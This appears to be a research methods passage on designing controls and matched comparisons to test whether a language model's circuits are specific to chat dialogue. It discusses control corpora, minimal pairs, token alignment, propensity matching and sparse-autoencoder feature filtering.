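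Manuals and how-to pages supply plenty of instructional text, but second-person fiction is much less common. Carroll and colleagues include an excerpt from Donald Grant Mitchell's *Dream Life* (1851), which has both first- and second-person narration. Searching ordinary novels for "you" will mostly turn up dialogue, and removing it brings back the problem of detecting direct speech. Text adventures are also unsuitable, because the player types a command and the program responds with text such as "You open the door", which makes the game a real exchange with its reader.

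### The nearest and farthest controls

A chat transcript pasted into a document is the closest control, and so the best test of whether a circuit is used only in the model's own chats. It can contain the same words as a real chat in the same order, with "User" and "Assistant" written as ordinary text instead of special tokens. If ablating the circuit hurts the model's performance on the chat but not on the transcript, the special tokens and the model's role are almost the only possible explanations.

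A chat transcript may fail as a control if the researcher copies the special tokens along with the words, because the model may then receive exactly the input it would receive in a chat. Even without those tokens, the model may adopt the assistant's role, as base models do when a document looks like an assistant's transcript. If disabling the circuit then worsened the model's predictions on the transcript, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might be treating the transcript as its own chat. Giving the speakers ordinary names, or placing the transcript inside a report that discusses it, makes the model less likely to do so.

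The transcript can also be part of a user's message in a real chat. Suppose a user pastes someone else's conversation about a flat tyre and asks for a summary. The reply should say "their tyre", not "your tyre", so the model has to distinguish the user in the transcript from the user making the request. If ablating the circuit made the model confuse the two, that would be strong evidence that the circuit identifies the person the model is currently addressing.

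Monologue without an addressee, such as a private note that begins "I got a flat tyre", is the control least like dialogue. It tests whether the model uses the circuit for all text. Most monologues do have an addressee. A lecturer speaks to students, a letter has a recipient, and people who talk to themselves may say "you idiot". The London-Lund Corpus of spoken British English contains monologues, but a researcher would have to remove those with listeners.

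A monologue differs from a chat in almost every way, so if ablating the circuit doesn't worsen the model's predictions on a monologue, we learn little about which difference mattered. If it does worsen them, the circuit is not confined to chats. With a pasted transcript, we learn more if the predictions don't get worse.

### Available corpora

RiQuA, a collection of annotated short stories and samples from novels, is particularly relevant because it records who is being spoken to in quotations as well as who is speaking. Serban and colleagues' size figures for the film subtitles, Reddit, Usenet and Ubuntu collections are about ten years old.

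| Corpus | Contents | Source and terms | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBank | 1,765 quotations from the openings of 86 novels | Public, with texts from Project Gutenberg | Openings tend to contain less speech. Speech to oneself is missing |
| Quote Annotator test set | 13,661 quotations from 6 complete novels | Public | Includes everything in quotation marks |
| RiQuA | 5,963 passages from short stories and novels | Public | Mixes direct and indirect speech, so researchers must filter it. Some texts are translations |
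| MovieSum | 2,200 screenplays | Collected from screenplay websites | Layout needed correction by hand |
| Cornell movie dialogs | 220,579 exchanges | Public, from scripts found online | Many very short excerpts and some empty entries |
| DramaCV | 499 plays | Public, with texts from Project Gutenberg | Only 287 complete plays remained after parsing. Some are centuries old |
| OpenSubtitles | Over 1 billion words | Taken from a subtitle website | No speaker labels |
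| TV-MMPC (Chang and colleagues) | 4,378 utterances from 200 television clips | CC BY-NC 4.0, which prohibits commercial use | Only four series, with famous characters |
| Reddit Corpus | 1.7 billion comments | Public comments | Many participants in one thread |
| Usenet Corpus | Over 7 billion words, 2005–2011 | Public posts | Many participants in one thread |
| Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus | 930,000 dialogues, 100 million words | Public chat logs | Missing messages. Narrow, technical subject matter |

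A text that anyone can download may still be under copyright. For example, the Quote Annotator set includes John Grisham's *The Litigators*, from 2011. Carroll and colleagues instead used only public-domain texts so that they could provide complete sources.

Older texts are easier to share, but a model may have memorised them. It could then complete a famous line without working out who "you" refers to. Chang and colleagues found that anonymising characters made models significantly worse at identifying speakers and addressees. Changing names and details in a well-known text would make this shortcut less likely. Natural texts also differ from chats in length and vocabulary, which researchers have to match separately.

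### Chatbot text among the controls

People publish their conversations with chatbots, and websites use chatbots to write pages, so a researcher who samples forum posts from the recent web may collect chatbot replies under human usernames. If a circuit matters on those posts, the researcher may mistakenly conclude that it is involved in conversations between people, when the text was copied from a chatbot conversation.

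Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which documents a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, gives a rough indication of the trend by counting phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "as a large language model" and "rich tapestry", in successive crawls of the web. Their frequency stayed about the same until the first crawls of 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. People also write these phrases, and much chatbot text contains none of them, so the counts don't measure what share of the web chatbots wrote. They are even weaker evidence of how many pages contain complete transcripts with a user and an assistant.

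Training data for base models also includes chatbot text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added deliberately, but some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Bill Yuchen Lin, who built a demo for chatting with base models, reports informally that the base version of Llama-3-8B often produces text saying that OpenAI made it. Chatbot replies in Meta's training data could explain this, though mentions of OpenAI in news and discussion might also contribute.

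Chatbot replies in the control texts distort the comparison between chats and other text. Chatbot replies in the pretraining data don't affect that comparison, but they weaken claims about the circuit's origin, since a base model may have learned to address a user from copied chats rather than from novels and forums. Removing contaminated control texts doesn't solve this second problem. Researchers would need to use a base model whose training data predates ChatGPT, or at least search the model's training data for chat transcripts.

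The simplest precaution is to use control texts written before the end of 2022. The novels, plays and older forum collections in the table all qualify. Pasted transcripts can also come from systems older than modern chatbots. Serban and colleagues list 15,000 telephone conversations, averaging about 14 turns, between human callers and an automated bus information service, and no language model wrote the service's replies.

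## Minimal pairs that change only the conversational frame

Researchers can make natural chats and novels more comparable by matching them on measured properties such as length. They can also write pairs of short texts that differ only in the property they want to test. These texts are less realistic, but if the circuit behaves differently on the two texts in a pair, there are fewer possible explanations.

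A test of specificity needs two kinds of change to the flat-tyre example. One replaces "I" with "He", which changes who got the flat tyre but keeps the conversational frame. The other moves "I got a flat tyre" unchanged from a chat into a novel, so that only the frame differs.

### Crossing person and frame

In a crossed design, every frame contains both an "I" version and a "He" version, so one scenario in four frames yields eight prompts. For each prompt the researcher measures $D$, the logit of "your" minus the logit of "his". The effect of the person in frame $f$ is

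$$S(f) = D(\text{I}, f) - D(\text{He}, f)$$

The values below are invented.

| Frame | $D$ after "I got a flat tyre" | $D$ after "He got a flat tyre" | $S$ | $S$ after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Quoted exchange | 1.5 | −3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Screenplay | 2.5 | −2.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Forum thread | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

$D$ is 1.5 lower in the novel than in the chat after both "I" and "He", so the model distinguishes the two people equally well in both frames. Novels contain a lot of "his", which could make the word more likely in both versions. A researcher who looked only at the "I" prompts, where $D$ is 3.0 in the chat and 1.5 in the novel, would wrongly conclude that the model is much better at addressing people in chats than in novels.

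Comparing only the frames would therefore turn up components that respond to novels in general, for example to narration or quotation marks. Comparing only "I" and "He" within chats would turn up components that distinguish the user from a third person, but not whether the model also uses them in novels. The interaction combines the two comparisons:

$$\Delta_f = S(\text{chat}) - S(f)$$

For the quoted exchange, the ablation changes the interaction from 0 to −3.5. This change is the evidence for specificity, because it means the ablation damaged the distinction between the two people more in the chat than in the novel. If the ablation had lowered $S$ by 4 in both frames, the interaction would have stayed at 0.

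The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose an ablation lowers $D$ from 7 to 5 in one frame and from 2 to 0 in another. The drop is two logits in both frames, but if "your" and "his" were the only options, the probability of "your" would fall from 99.9% to 99.3% in the first and from 88% to 50% in the second. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results of the ablation.

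### Writing the prompts

Most circuit methods score a single next token, so the behaviour has to be visible there. "Your" and "his" meet this condition. Longer answers can also work if their first tokens differ.

Fixing the opening "Sorry about" makes the next token easy to interpret, but the researcher has then already started the reply, so the test cannot show how the model comes to reply instead of continuing the user's message. Varying the opening is also useful, because a component that only makes "your" more likely will not help after "That must have annoyed", where the choice is between "you" and "him".

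The two versions should differ in as little as possible. "I got" and "He got" share a verb form, whereas "I have" would have to become "He has". Even so, a model could solve the flat-tyre pair by associating "He" with "his", without working out who is speaking to whom. Putting both people in both versions prevents this:

- "He drove home and I got a flat tyre" calls for "your".
- "I drove home and he got a flat tyre" calls for "his".

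A model could still succeed here by following the last pronoun, so some prompts should reverse the order, as in "I got a flat tyre after he drove home".

Each answer should also be correct equally often. Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman (2024), in *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me*, wrote 156 questions about whom the Turkish word for "I" refers to. The answer was the speaker in three quarters of them, so a model that always chose the speaker would score 75%, more than GPT-4's average of 72%. The researchers therefore also reported separate scores for each answer. They filled in names at random, and they asked open models every question twice, reversing the options the second time, so that a preference for one position would cancel out.

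### Aligning tokens and positions

If two prompts differ in one token, every other token has the same position in both, so a researcher can patch activations from one prompt into the same positions in the other. But words that look the same may be different tokens. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "I" at the start of a line is a different token from "I" in the middle of a sentence. Some can also merge an opening quotation mark with the next letter. Because of these differences, the only safe check is to run the tokeniser on every prompt.

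Token positions are harder to align across frames, because "said Ben" and a role marker usually have different numbers of tokens. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two common solutions. Full alignment draws all prompts from one template, such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", so each position has the same meaning in every prompt. Partial alignment matches only a few important tokens. For the task in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk, matching five tokens was enough to build a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour.

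Haklay and colleagues propose a third solution, a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span "Subject" although their lengths differ. The method calculates the importance of each connection at the actual token positions, adds up the scores within each span, and averages the sums over all prompts. A schema for the flat-tyre example could look like this:

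| Span | Chat | Quoted exchange |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | User marker | Ben said, " |
| Person | I/He | I/He |
| Event | got a flat tyre. | got a flat tyre. |
| Change of speaker | End-of-turn and assistant markers | " Ana replied, " |
| Opening of the reply | Sorry about | Sorry about |

The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the novel has "Ben said" before his words, where a chat has its role marker, rather than "said Ben" after them.

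Ignoring positions can give misleading results because a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another may get a total score near zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for the John and Mary task with and without such cancellation. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. They also found the opposite problem, in which many small effects outrank one large effect. Schemas reduce both problems but may not remove them, since the method still adds up scores within each span. Small effects can add up over more positions in a long phrase between two speeches in a novel than in a short chat marker.

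### Checking the model and holding out templates

Before ablating the circuit, researchers should check that the model distinguishes "I" from "He" in every frame. If the model already fails in the novel frame, the ablation will do little damage there, and the circuit will look specific to chats even if it isn't.

When the model fails on some prompts, researchers can keep only the scenarios that it gets right in all frames. Filtering each frame separately would leave different scenarios in each, and probably easier ones in the frames where the model is weakest. Haklay and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly. Other researchers keep the errors so that their results reflect the whole task. For comparing frames, filtering seems better, provided that researchers report how many scenarios they dropped. If few prompts in the novel frame remain, the result may not apply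 to novels in general.

Researchers also need fresh prompts for the final test, or they may mistake a peculiarity of their examples for a property of the model. In one experiment, Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find a circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. All of these prompts followed the sentence about the war, so the evaluation did not test the circuit on a different sentence. A circuit found with "Ana replied" might depend on the word "replied", and new names or objects would not reveal this. Holding out entire templates is therefore better. The final test could use "Ana turned to Ben and said", a different opening for the reply, and a story about lost keys.

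### When "I" has to become "your"

The second-person version of the flat-tyre example removes both the reply and the need to change "I" to "your". If an ablation harms the model's predictions on the dialogue but not on the prose, the circuit may be specific to dialogue, or it may only convert one speaker's pronouns into another's.

Researchers can separate these explanations by adding dialogue in which the speaker stays the same and prose in which "I" has to become "your". The correct next word in all four texts below is "your".

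| | "You" becomes "your" | "I" becomes "your" |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Ana said, "You got a flat tyre. I'm sorry about | Ben said, "I got a flat tyre." Ana replied, "Sorry about |
| Second-person prose | You got a flat tyre. Ana is sorry about | You told Ben, "I got a flat tyre." Ana is sorry about |

Each text also needs a partner whose next word should be "his". For the text at the bottom right, this is "Ben told you, 'I got a flat tyre.' Ana is sorry about". Both versions mention Ben, "you" and "I", so the model has to work out who said "I". If the ablation harms both texts in the right-hand column and neither in the left-hand column, the circuit converts pronouns. If it harms both dialogues and neither prose text, the circuit is used for dialogue even when no pronoun has to change.

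The text at the bottom right works because quotation marks change whom "I" refers to. They also change whom "you" refers to, and *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) uses this effect to test language models. In one item, the writer says he will call the reader Ryan, then reports that Dylan, while speaking to Samuel, "said that Gregory saw you at the conference". Here "you" is Ryan. If the writer quotes Dylan directly, as in 'he said "Gregory saw you at the conference"', then "you" is Samuel.

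The dataset crosses this change with a change in an earlier sentence, which says that Gregory talked to either Ryan or Samuel at the conference. The choice of name makes one answer more plausible but should not affect whom "you" refers to. For each of the words "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow", the dataset has 100 sentences in four versions, for a total of 1,600 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked a quarter of them.

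The four models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Without quotation marks, they averaged 99% accuracy on "I". Inside quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini scored above 94% and Claude 89%, but DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 17% when the context favoured the wrong person. All four models did worse on "you" than on "I", especially inside quotation marks, and tended to choose whichever person the context favoured. The best result on "you" was Gemini's 92% without quotation marks.

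The accuracies for "you" may be inverted. The examples printed with the study swap the labels of the two answers, so that Samuel counts as correct for reported speech and Ryan for quoted speech. The effect of the context suggests that the researchers did not use these labels to score the models. If they had, the results would mean that the models chose Samuel less often when the text placed him at the conference. The released data should show which labels they used.

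These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But researchers often study circuits in small models, which may do worse, so they can't assume that a model that handles "you" in a chat also handles it in quoted speech. The study did not examine the models' internal computations. To use its items for finding circuits, a researcher could replace the question with an unfinished sentence such as "The person Gregory saw was" and compare the logits of "Ryan" and "Samuel".

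### When copying solves the task

Language models are good at repeating words from earlier in a text. If the user writes "I got a flat tyre. What's your advice?", the model may produce "your" in its reply partly because the word has just occurred. A system message such as "Keep your answers short" could have the same effect, and a novel's narration may already contain "his". An ablation that impairs copying would then look as if it had damaged the circuit that identifies the addressee.

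The simplest fix is to remove "your" and "his" from the text before the point of measurement. Where this isn't possible, every version can include each word once, with "your" last in half of the prompts and "his" last in the other half.

*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) looks for circuits that handle discourse relations, the links between statements that words like "so" and "but" express. Each prompt includes, by design, two possible endings, for example "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". The model should choose the first after "Bob is hungry, so" and the second after "Bob is hungry, but". Since both endings appear in both prompts, the model can copy its answer, but the correct choice depends on the linking word.

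The dataset contains 27,754 such pairs from four annotated collections, whose texts include news articles and chat messages between players of the board game Catan. Miao and Kan took up to 50 original passages for each relation in each collection and combined each passage with five alternative linking words. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new endings. One of the researchers checked 40 and found them all valid. The two prompts in a pair can differ in length because the linking words range from "so" to "in other words".

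GPT-2 medium could not do this task at first, even after training on the format. It chose correctly 46% of the time with the original linking word and 58% with the alternative. On average, it scored GPT-4o-mini's ending 0.61 logits higher than the other ending when GPT-4o-mini's was wrong and 2.01 higher when it was right. Changing the linking word shifted this difference by only 1.4 logits, so testing only the alternative words would have made the model seem better than it was. Miao and Kan conclude that the generated endings were easier to interpret, although a general preference for the endings' plain style would produce similar results.

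Further training on separate examples raised the accuracy to 80% and the shift to 13.7 logits. Miao and Kan therefore found their circuits in a model trained for the task. A test of specificity should avoid this step where possible, because training a model on quoted exchanges might create the overlap between chats and novels that the researchers are looking for.

Miao and Kan then measured how much of the model's normal logit difference a circuit restored when they patched its connections from the original prompt into the alternative one. About 200 connections, or 0.2% of the model's total, restored around 90%, while random sets of that size restored almost nothing. The circuit for the John and Mary task, which copies a name, levelled off at about 50%. Miao and Kan take the remaining gap as evidence of skills specific to discourse. However, the name-copying circuit did as well as the discourse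 circuits, or better, on the relations marked by "and" and "in other words", so there is little reason to think that the discourse circuits do anything special for these two.

Circuits found in news articles also worked on the other collections, but least well on the game chat. There, 100 connections restored only 50% of the logit difference, although about 200 were enough to match circuits found in the game chat itself. The failures included the message "yay!!!!!" and one that left out the word "I". Game chat is a conversation, but its sentences are also shorter and less formal than those in news, so this result cannot show which difference mattered. To find out, the researchers would have had to put the same sentences in both kinds of text.

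### The same words in different turn markers

Chat markers cause a similar problem, because nothing in a novel corresponds to them exactly. A component that responds to the assistant marker will look specific to chats even if it only registers that someone else has started to speak. Researchers can test for this by keeping both speeches the same and changing only the markers around them:

| Version | Before "I/He got a flat tyre." | Before "Sorry about" |
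|---|---|---|
| Chat | The template's user marker | The template's end-of-turn and assistant markers |
| Roles in ordinary text | User: | Assistant: |
| Script | BEN: | ANA: |
| Forum | ben_84 wrote: | ana_k replied: |

Each speech starts on a new line, so its tokens are the same in every version. The markers may still differ in length. Extra line breaks can pad the shorter ones, but they are unusual in a chat and could affect the model, so it may be safer to align only the speeches.

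Neighbouring rows in the table differ in fewer ways than a chat and a real novel do. If an ablation harms the chat and the version with roles in ordinary text but not the script, the circuit probably depends on the role names. If the ablation harms all four versions, the circuit does not depend on any particular marker. None of the versions has a narrator, though, so a novel could still give a different result.

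If the ablation harms performance only on the chat version, the cause could be either the special tokens or the model's role as the assistant. Swapping the roles separates the two. The assistant now says "I got a flat tyre", and the user's turn opens with "Sorry about". The special tokens remain and the correct next word is still "your", but the model is predicting what the user will say. *The Self-Correction Illusion* uses the same idea in its role experiment.

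If the ablation lowers performance on both versions, the circuit works whichever participant is speaking. If it lowers performance only on the original chat, the circuit depends on the model speaking as the assistant. The second result is convincing only if the intact model can choose "your" in the user's turn. Developers often train chat models to predict only the assistant's words, so a model may be much worse at predicting the user's.

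## Matching real chats with real control texts

Constructed pairs are short and artificial, and a researcher can write only a few types. A circuit that chooses "your" after "Sorry about" may have little effect in a real chat, where the user describes a problem over three paragraphs and the reply opens with a list. A claim that a circuit is specific to dialogue therefore also has to hold on natural text.

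Studies of other tasks suggest caution. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), earlier researchers found that just paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit.

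Synthetic text can still lead to the right components. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes four attention heads in the model OLMoE that help it continue sequences it has already seen. The search for these heads used synthetic text, but ablating them also impaired copying on ordinary web text. The effect on the model's top prediction was 7.5 times that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

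### Properties to equate

Any of the following differences between real chats and control texts can look like an effect of dialogue:

| Property | How it can mimic a dialogue effect | What to equate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A component has more chances to be active in a longer text | Number of tokens in each excerpt |
| Token position | A component may respond to the start of a text, and replies in chats often come early | Distance from the start to the point of measurement |
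| Pronouns | A component may respond to every "you" and "I", whoever is speaking | Pronouns per 100 tokens |
| Questions | Users ask a lot of questions, and a component may respond to question marks | Share of turns with a question |
| Punctuation | Novels have quotation marks, and chatbot replies have lists | Counts of each mark |
| Topic | A component for computer code will be more active in chats than in novels | Subject matter |
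| Formality | A component may respond to slang or contractions | A formality score, or the rate of contractions |
| Predictability | An ablation can do little damage where the model already predicts badly | Average log-probability per token |

A chat with more pronouns than a passage from a novel can seem to activate a feature much more often, even if the feature responds to each pronoun the same way in both. Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as active in a text if it fired on any "you" or "I". Texts with these words contained about two of them on average. If a feature fires independently on 40% of pronouns, it will be active in $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of texts with two pronouns and in 92% of texts with five.

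Punctuation can be a problem because some features appear to track it directly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists one feature for full stops and another for opening quotation marks before dialogue or official statements. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only a rough guide. But in novels, a feature for opening quotation marks could easily be mistaken for a feature for conversation.

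Predictability is harder to match than the other properties. The circuit under study may help the model predict replies in chats. If so, matching chats and control texts on the probability of the reply would hide part of the circuit's effect. Measuring predictability only on the text before the reply is safer.

Matching texts on one property does not match them on others, as Devbunova (2026) showed in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to distinguish test questions from ordinary use. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using standard benchmark questions and the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so Devbunova divided the questions into 30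 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 texts of each kind.

The probe still relied on layout to identify tests. When a language model rewrote the chat messages in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect. Training a second probe on chats and tests in both layouts reduced the error to 7.2%. However, the prompts used to evaluate it came from the same four datasets as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets.

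The language model also filled in answers in some of the messages it rewrote. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the original probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests. Researchers who rewrite chats as novels should check for similar additions.

### Matching, stratification and regression

Researchers can account for differences in properties between chats and control texts in several ways. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each chat with the most similar control text and usually discards texts without a close match. Stratification sorts texts into groups with similar values, such as Devbunova's length bins, and compares chats with controls only within each group. Regression adjustment keeps every text and estimates the effects of the chat frame and the other properties together.

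Suppose a researcher ablates a head in 1,000 chats and 1,000 forum exchanges and measures how much the log-probability of the reply's first word drops. The message before the reply contains a question in 80% of the chats but only 30% of the forum exchanges.

| Texts | Chats | Mean loss | Forum exchanges | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a question | 800 | 0.50 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Without a question | 200 | 0.10 | 700 | 0.10 |
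| All | 1,000 | 0.42 | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| Matched on questions | 500 | 0.34 | 500 | 0.34 |

Overall, the ablation seems to do almost twice as much damage in chats. Within each stratum, however, the damage is the same. Nearest-neighbour matching finds 300 pairs with a question and 200 without, and the difference disappears there too. For regression adjustment, the researcher fits

$$\text{loss} = a + b \cdot \text{chat} + c \cdot \text{question}$$

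where "chat" and "question" are 1 or 0. The result is $a = 0.10$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.40$, so the head matters for answering questions and the chat frame adds nothing.

*Text and Causal Inference* (2020) points out that exact matches are nearly impossible to find when texts must match on many properties. A researcher then has to choose how to represent each text, how to measure the distance between two texts and how to pair them. To match on topic, a researcher can turn each text into a vector and pair texts by the angle between their vectors, as *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (2020) does with a fast search for nearest neighbours. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) matches similar articles from different news sources before comparing their partisan leanings. Matching chats with forum threads about the same faults in the same software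 would similarly control for topic.

Another option is to match on the propensity score, here the estimated probability that a text is a chat, given its measured properties. Texts with similar scores can form pairs even if no single property matches exactly. The score should not use every word in the text, because a classifier would then recognise almost every chat and few novels would have a comparable score. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) also warns that scores estimated from text are generally biased when the text gives only indirect evidence of the property that matters.

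After matching, researchers have to check that it worked. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, explains that conclusions from propensity-score matching are valid only if the measured properties have similar distributions in the matched groups. A common check is the standardised difference:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{chat}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{\sqrt{(s^2_{\text{chat}} + s^2_{\text{control}})/2}}$$

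Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of a property and $s^2$ its variance. For questions in the example above, $d$ is 1.16 before matching and 0 afterwards. Many researchers treat a value above 0.1 as a substantial imbalance, but *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* notes that others accept 0.25. Every property needs checking because matching can make some differences larger. In that study, matching reduced the difference in attendance at prenatal classes from 0.80 to 0.12 but increased the difference in a measure of irritation from 0.08 to 0.30.

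A significance test is a poor substitute for this check. Matching discards texts, and a test on fewer texts is less likely to detect a difference even if the imbalance is as large as before. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 medical articles and found that significance tests were the most common check among the articles that reported one.

Chats and control texts can also have similar averages but different spreads. If the chats are all short and the novel excerpts range from one sentence to ten pages, a regression that adjusts for length has to extrapolate beyond the lengths of the chats. *Does capitation affect patient satisfaction and prevalence of out-of-pocket payments* cites a guideline that regression adjustment may be unreliable when the ratio of the two groups' variances is below 0.8 or above 1.25.

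Strict matching can leave very little text. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for common and rare tokens, they used only lowercase words and matched their lengths, because rare tokens tend to be longer and more often capitalised. This left 703 tokens in each of the four frequency bands they compared. They excluded the rarest band from the main comparison because it had only 97 lowercase tokens. Matching chats with novels on eight properties could leave only passages that are unusual for novels.

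### Overmatching

Some properties, such as turn-taking and second-person address, should differ between the chats and the controls. If a researcher matches them, the controls become conversations too. A circuit used in all conversation will then show no difference between the groups, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it is unrelated to dialogue.

Epidemiologists call a similar mistake overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* describes its main form as adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces its effect. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that a variable may need adjustment for one question but not for another. If A affects both Z and the outcome, researchers must adjust for A to estimate the effect of Z, but adjusting for Z would bias the estimated effect of A.

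This advice doesn't transfer directly to chats. Conversation also causes people to ask questions, so question frequency is a mediator too, and adjusting for it would be wrong if we wanted to estimate the total effect of conversation. But calling a circuit specific to dialogue means that it responds to conversation itself, and a head that responds only to questions would not support that claim.

A practical rule is to imagine an example of the text named in the hypothesis without the property. If the example still belongs to that kind of text, the property merely accompanies it, and researchers should equate it. If it no longer belongs, the property is part of the definition and should stay unequal. Two people can have a conversation without asking any questions, but not without taking turns. The result depends on the hypothesis:

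| Hypothesis: the circuit serves | Leave unequal | Equate, besides length, topic and the like |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own chats | The model's role as a participant | Turn-taking, second-person address and, where possible, turn labels |
| Any depicted exchange | Turn-taking between speakers | Question and pronoun frequency |
| Any text that addresses a "you" | Second-person address | Turn-taking and question frequency |

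Pronoun frequency can be hard to match in novels because the passages with the most "you" may be arguments and proposals. Researchers can avoid selecting such passages by measuring the damage at each "you" that refers to an addressee, instead of averaging over the whole text. If it is unclear whether a property defines conversation, they should report results with and without matching on it.

### Filtering out features that follow wording

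Researchers can only match texts on properties they have thought of. They can also change the wording of the chats and discard features that stop being active. Danilov and colleagues did this for their assistant, persona and story settings. They changed "You are" in the persona instructions to "You're" or "Respond as", and replaced the story request with "Tell a story" or with an opening for the model to continue. They kept a feature only if it was active in at least 40% of the samples under each variation.

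The threshold is low because a sparse autoencoder may split one concept into several features. Danilov and colleagues assumed about 2.5 features per concept, each active in $1/2.5 = 40\%$ of the samples. A feature that dropped from 100% to 40% after a small change in wording would therefore still pass the filter. Danilov and colleagues also did not apply the filter to the features they found at "you" and "I", since these words occur in different places in each text. Those features may be the most important in a circuit for addressing the user.

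Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used stricter tests on features that seemed to represent reasoning. They first give a mathematical reason to expect that many such features follow wording instead. In a simplified model, the activation on a reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies between reasoning texts, spread over $k - 1$ other directions. Each of those directions receives only about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. With a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$, the autoencoder sets entries smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. If $k$ is large, it can therefore keep the cue and lose almost everything else. In chats, the cue might be "you" or an end-of-turn marker.

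For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This made 45–90% of the features more active. These figures include small effects and reflect the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens, so the upper end may overstate how many features depend mainly on single words.

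They used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features. For each one, Gemini wrote non-reasoning text that might activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that might not. None of the 248 features passed. Since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, a feature could fail even if it tracked reasoning in most ordinary text. Researchers could test a supposed dialogue feature in the same way, by adding "thanks" and "you" to an encyclopedia article and paraphrasing chats to avoid these words.

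### Estimating the share of each property

Probes like Devbunova's are decoding probes, which predict a property from a model's activations. Their accuracies are hard to compare across properties. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy for identifying the speaker from a speech model's activations and 70.3% for identifying the speech sound. This does not mean that the speaker matters more in the model, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and a probe can succeed by using a correlated property.

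Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction. Their encoding probe uses regression to predict the activations from all the properties at once. They then remove one group of properties, fit the regression again and measure how much worse the prediction becomes:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2, \qquad c_j = UV_{\text{without } j} - UV_{\text{full}}$$

$UV$ is the unexplained variance, the squared error of the prediction divided by the total variation in the activations. $c_j$ is the contribution of property $j$, the part of the variation that no other property in the regression can explain. In the speech model, the speaker's identity was easier to decode than the speech sounds but contributed less.

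To apply the method to chats, a researcher could predict a layer's activations from length, position, pronouns, questions, topic and a label for whether the text is a chat. Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.60 with all the properties, 0.61 without the chat label, 0.64 without questions and 0.75 without either. Removing only the chat label adds 0.01 and removing only questions adds 0.04, but removing both adds 0.15. Either property could explain the remaining 0.10. Separating their effects requires more chats without questions and more control texts with them.

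A property's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers represent it. When Shen and colleagues reduced their representation of vocabulary from 100 numbers per word to 25, its contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. A topic vector with 100 numbers would have a similar advantage over a single yes-or-no label for chat, so comparing the same property across layers or models is safer than ranking different properties. The method is also linear and, like other ways of reading activations, cannot show that the model uses the information.

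## Finding candidate circuits and comparing them across texts

Language models have too many connections for researchers to study each one closely. Even in Pythia-410M, a small open model, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted 80,581 connections between components. Researchers therefore rank candidates first and examine the highest-ranked ones. A contrast localizer ranks units by how differently they respond to two kinds of text. Attribution patching ranks components or connections by their estimated effect on the model's output.

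### Contrast localizers

Neuroscientists look for the brain regions behind an ability by recording activity in two conditions, only one of which requires the ability. Jamaa and colleagues apply this method to language models. Their units are the individual entries of the vector that each layer outputs. They average a unit's activation over all the tokens of a text, then compare the averages for two sets of texts using Welch's t:

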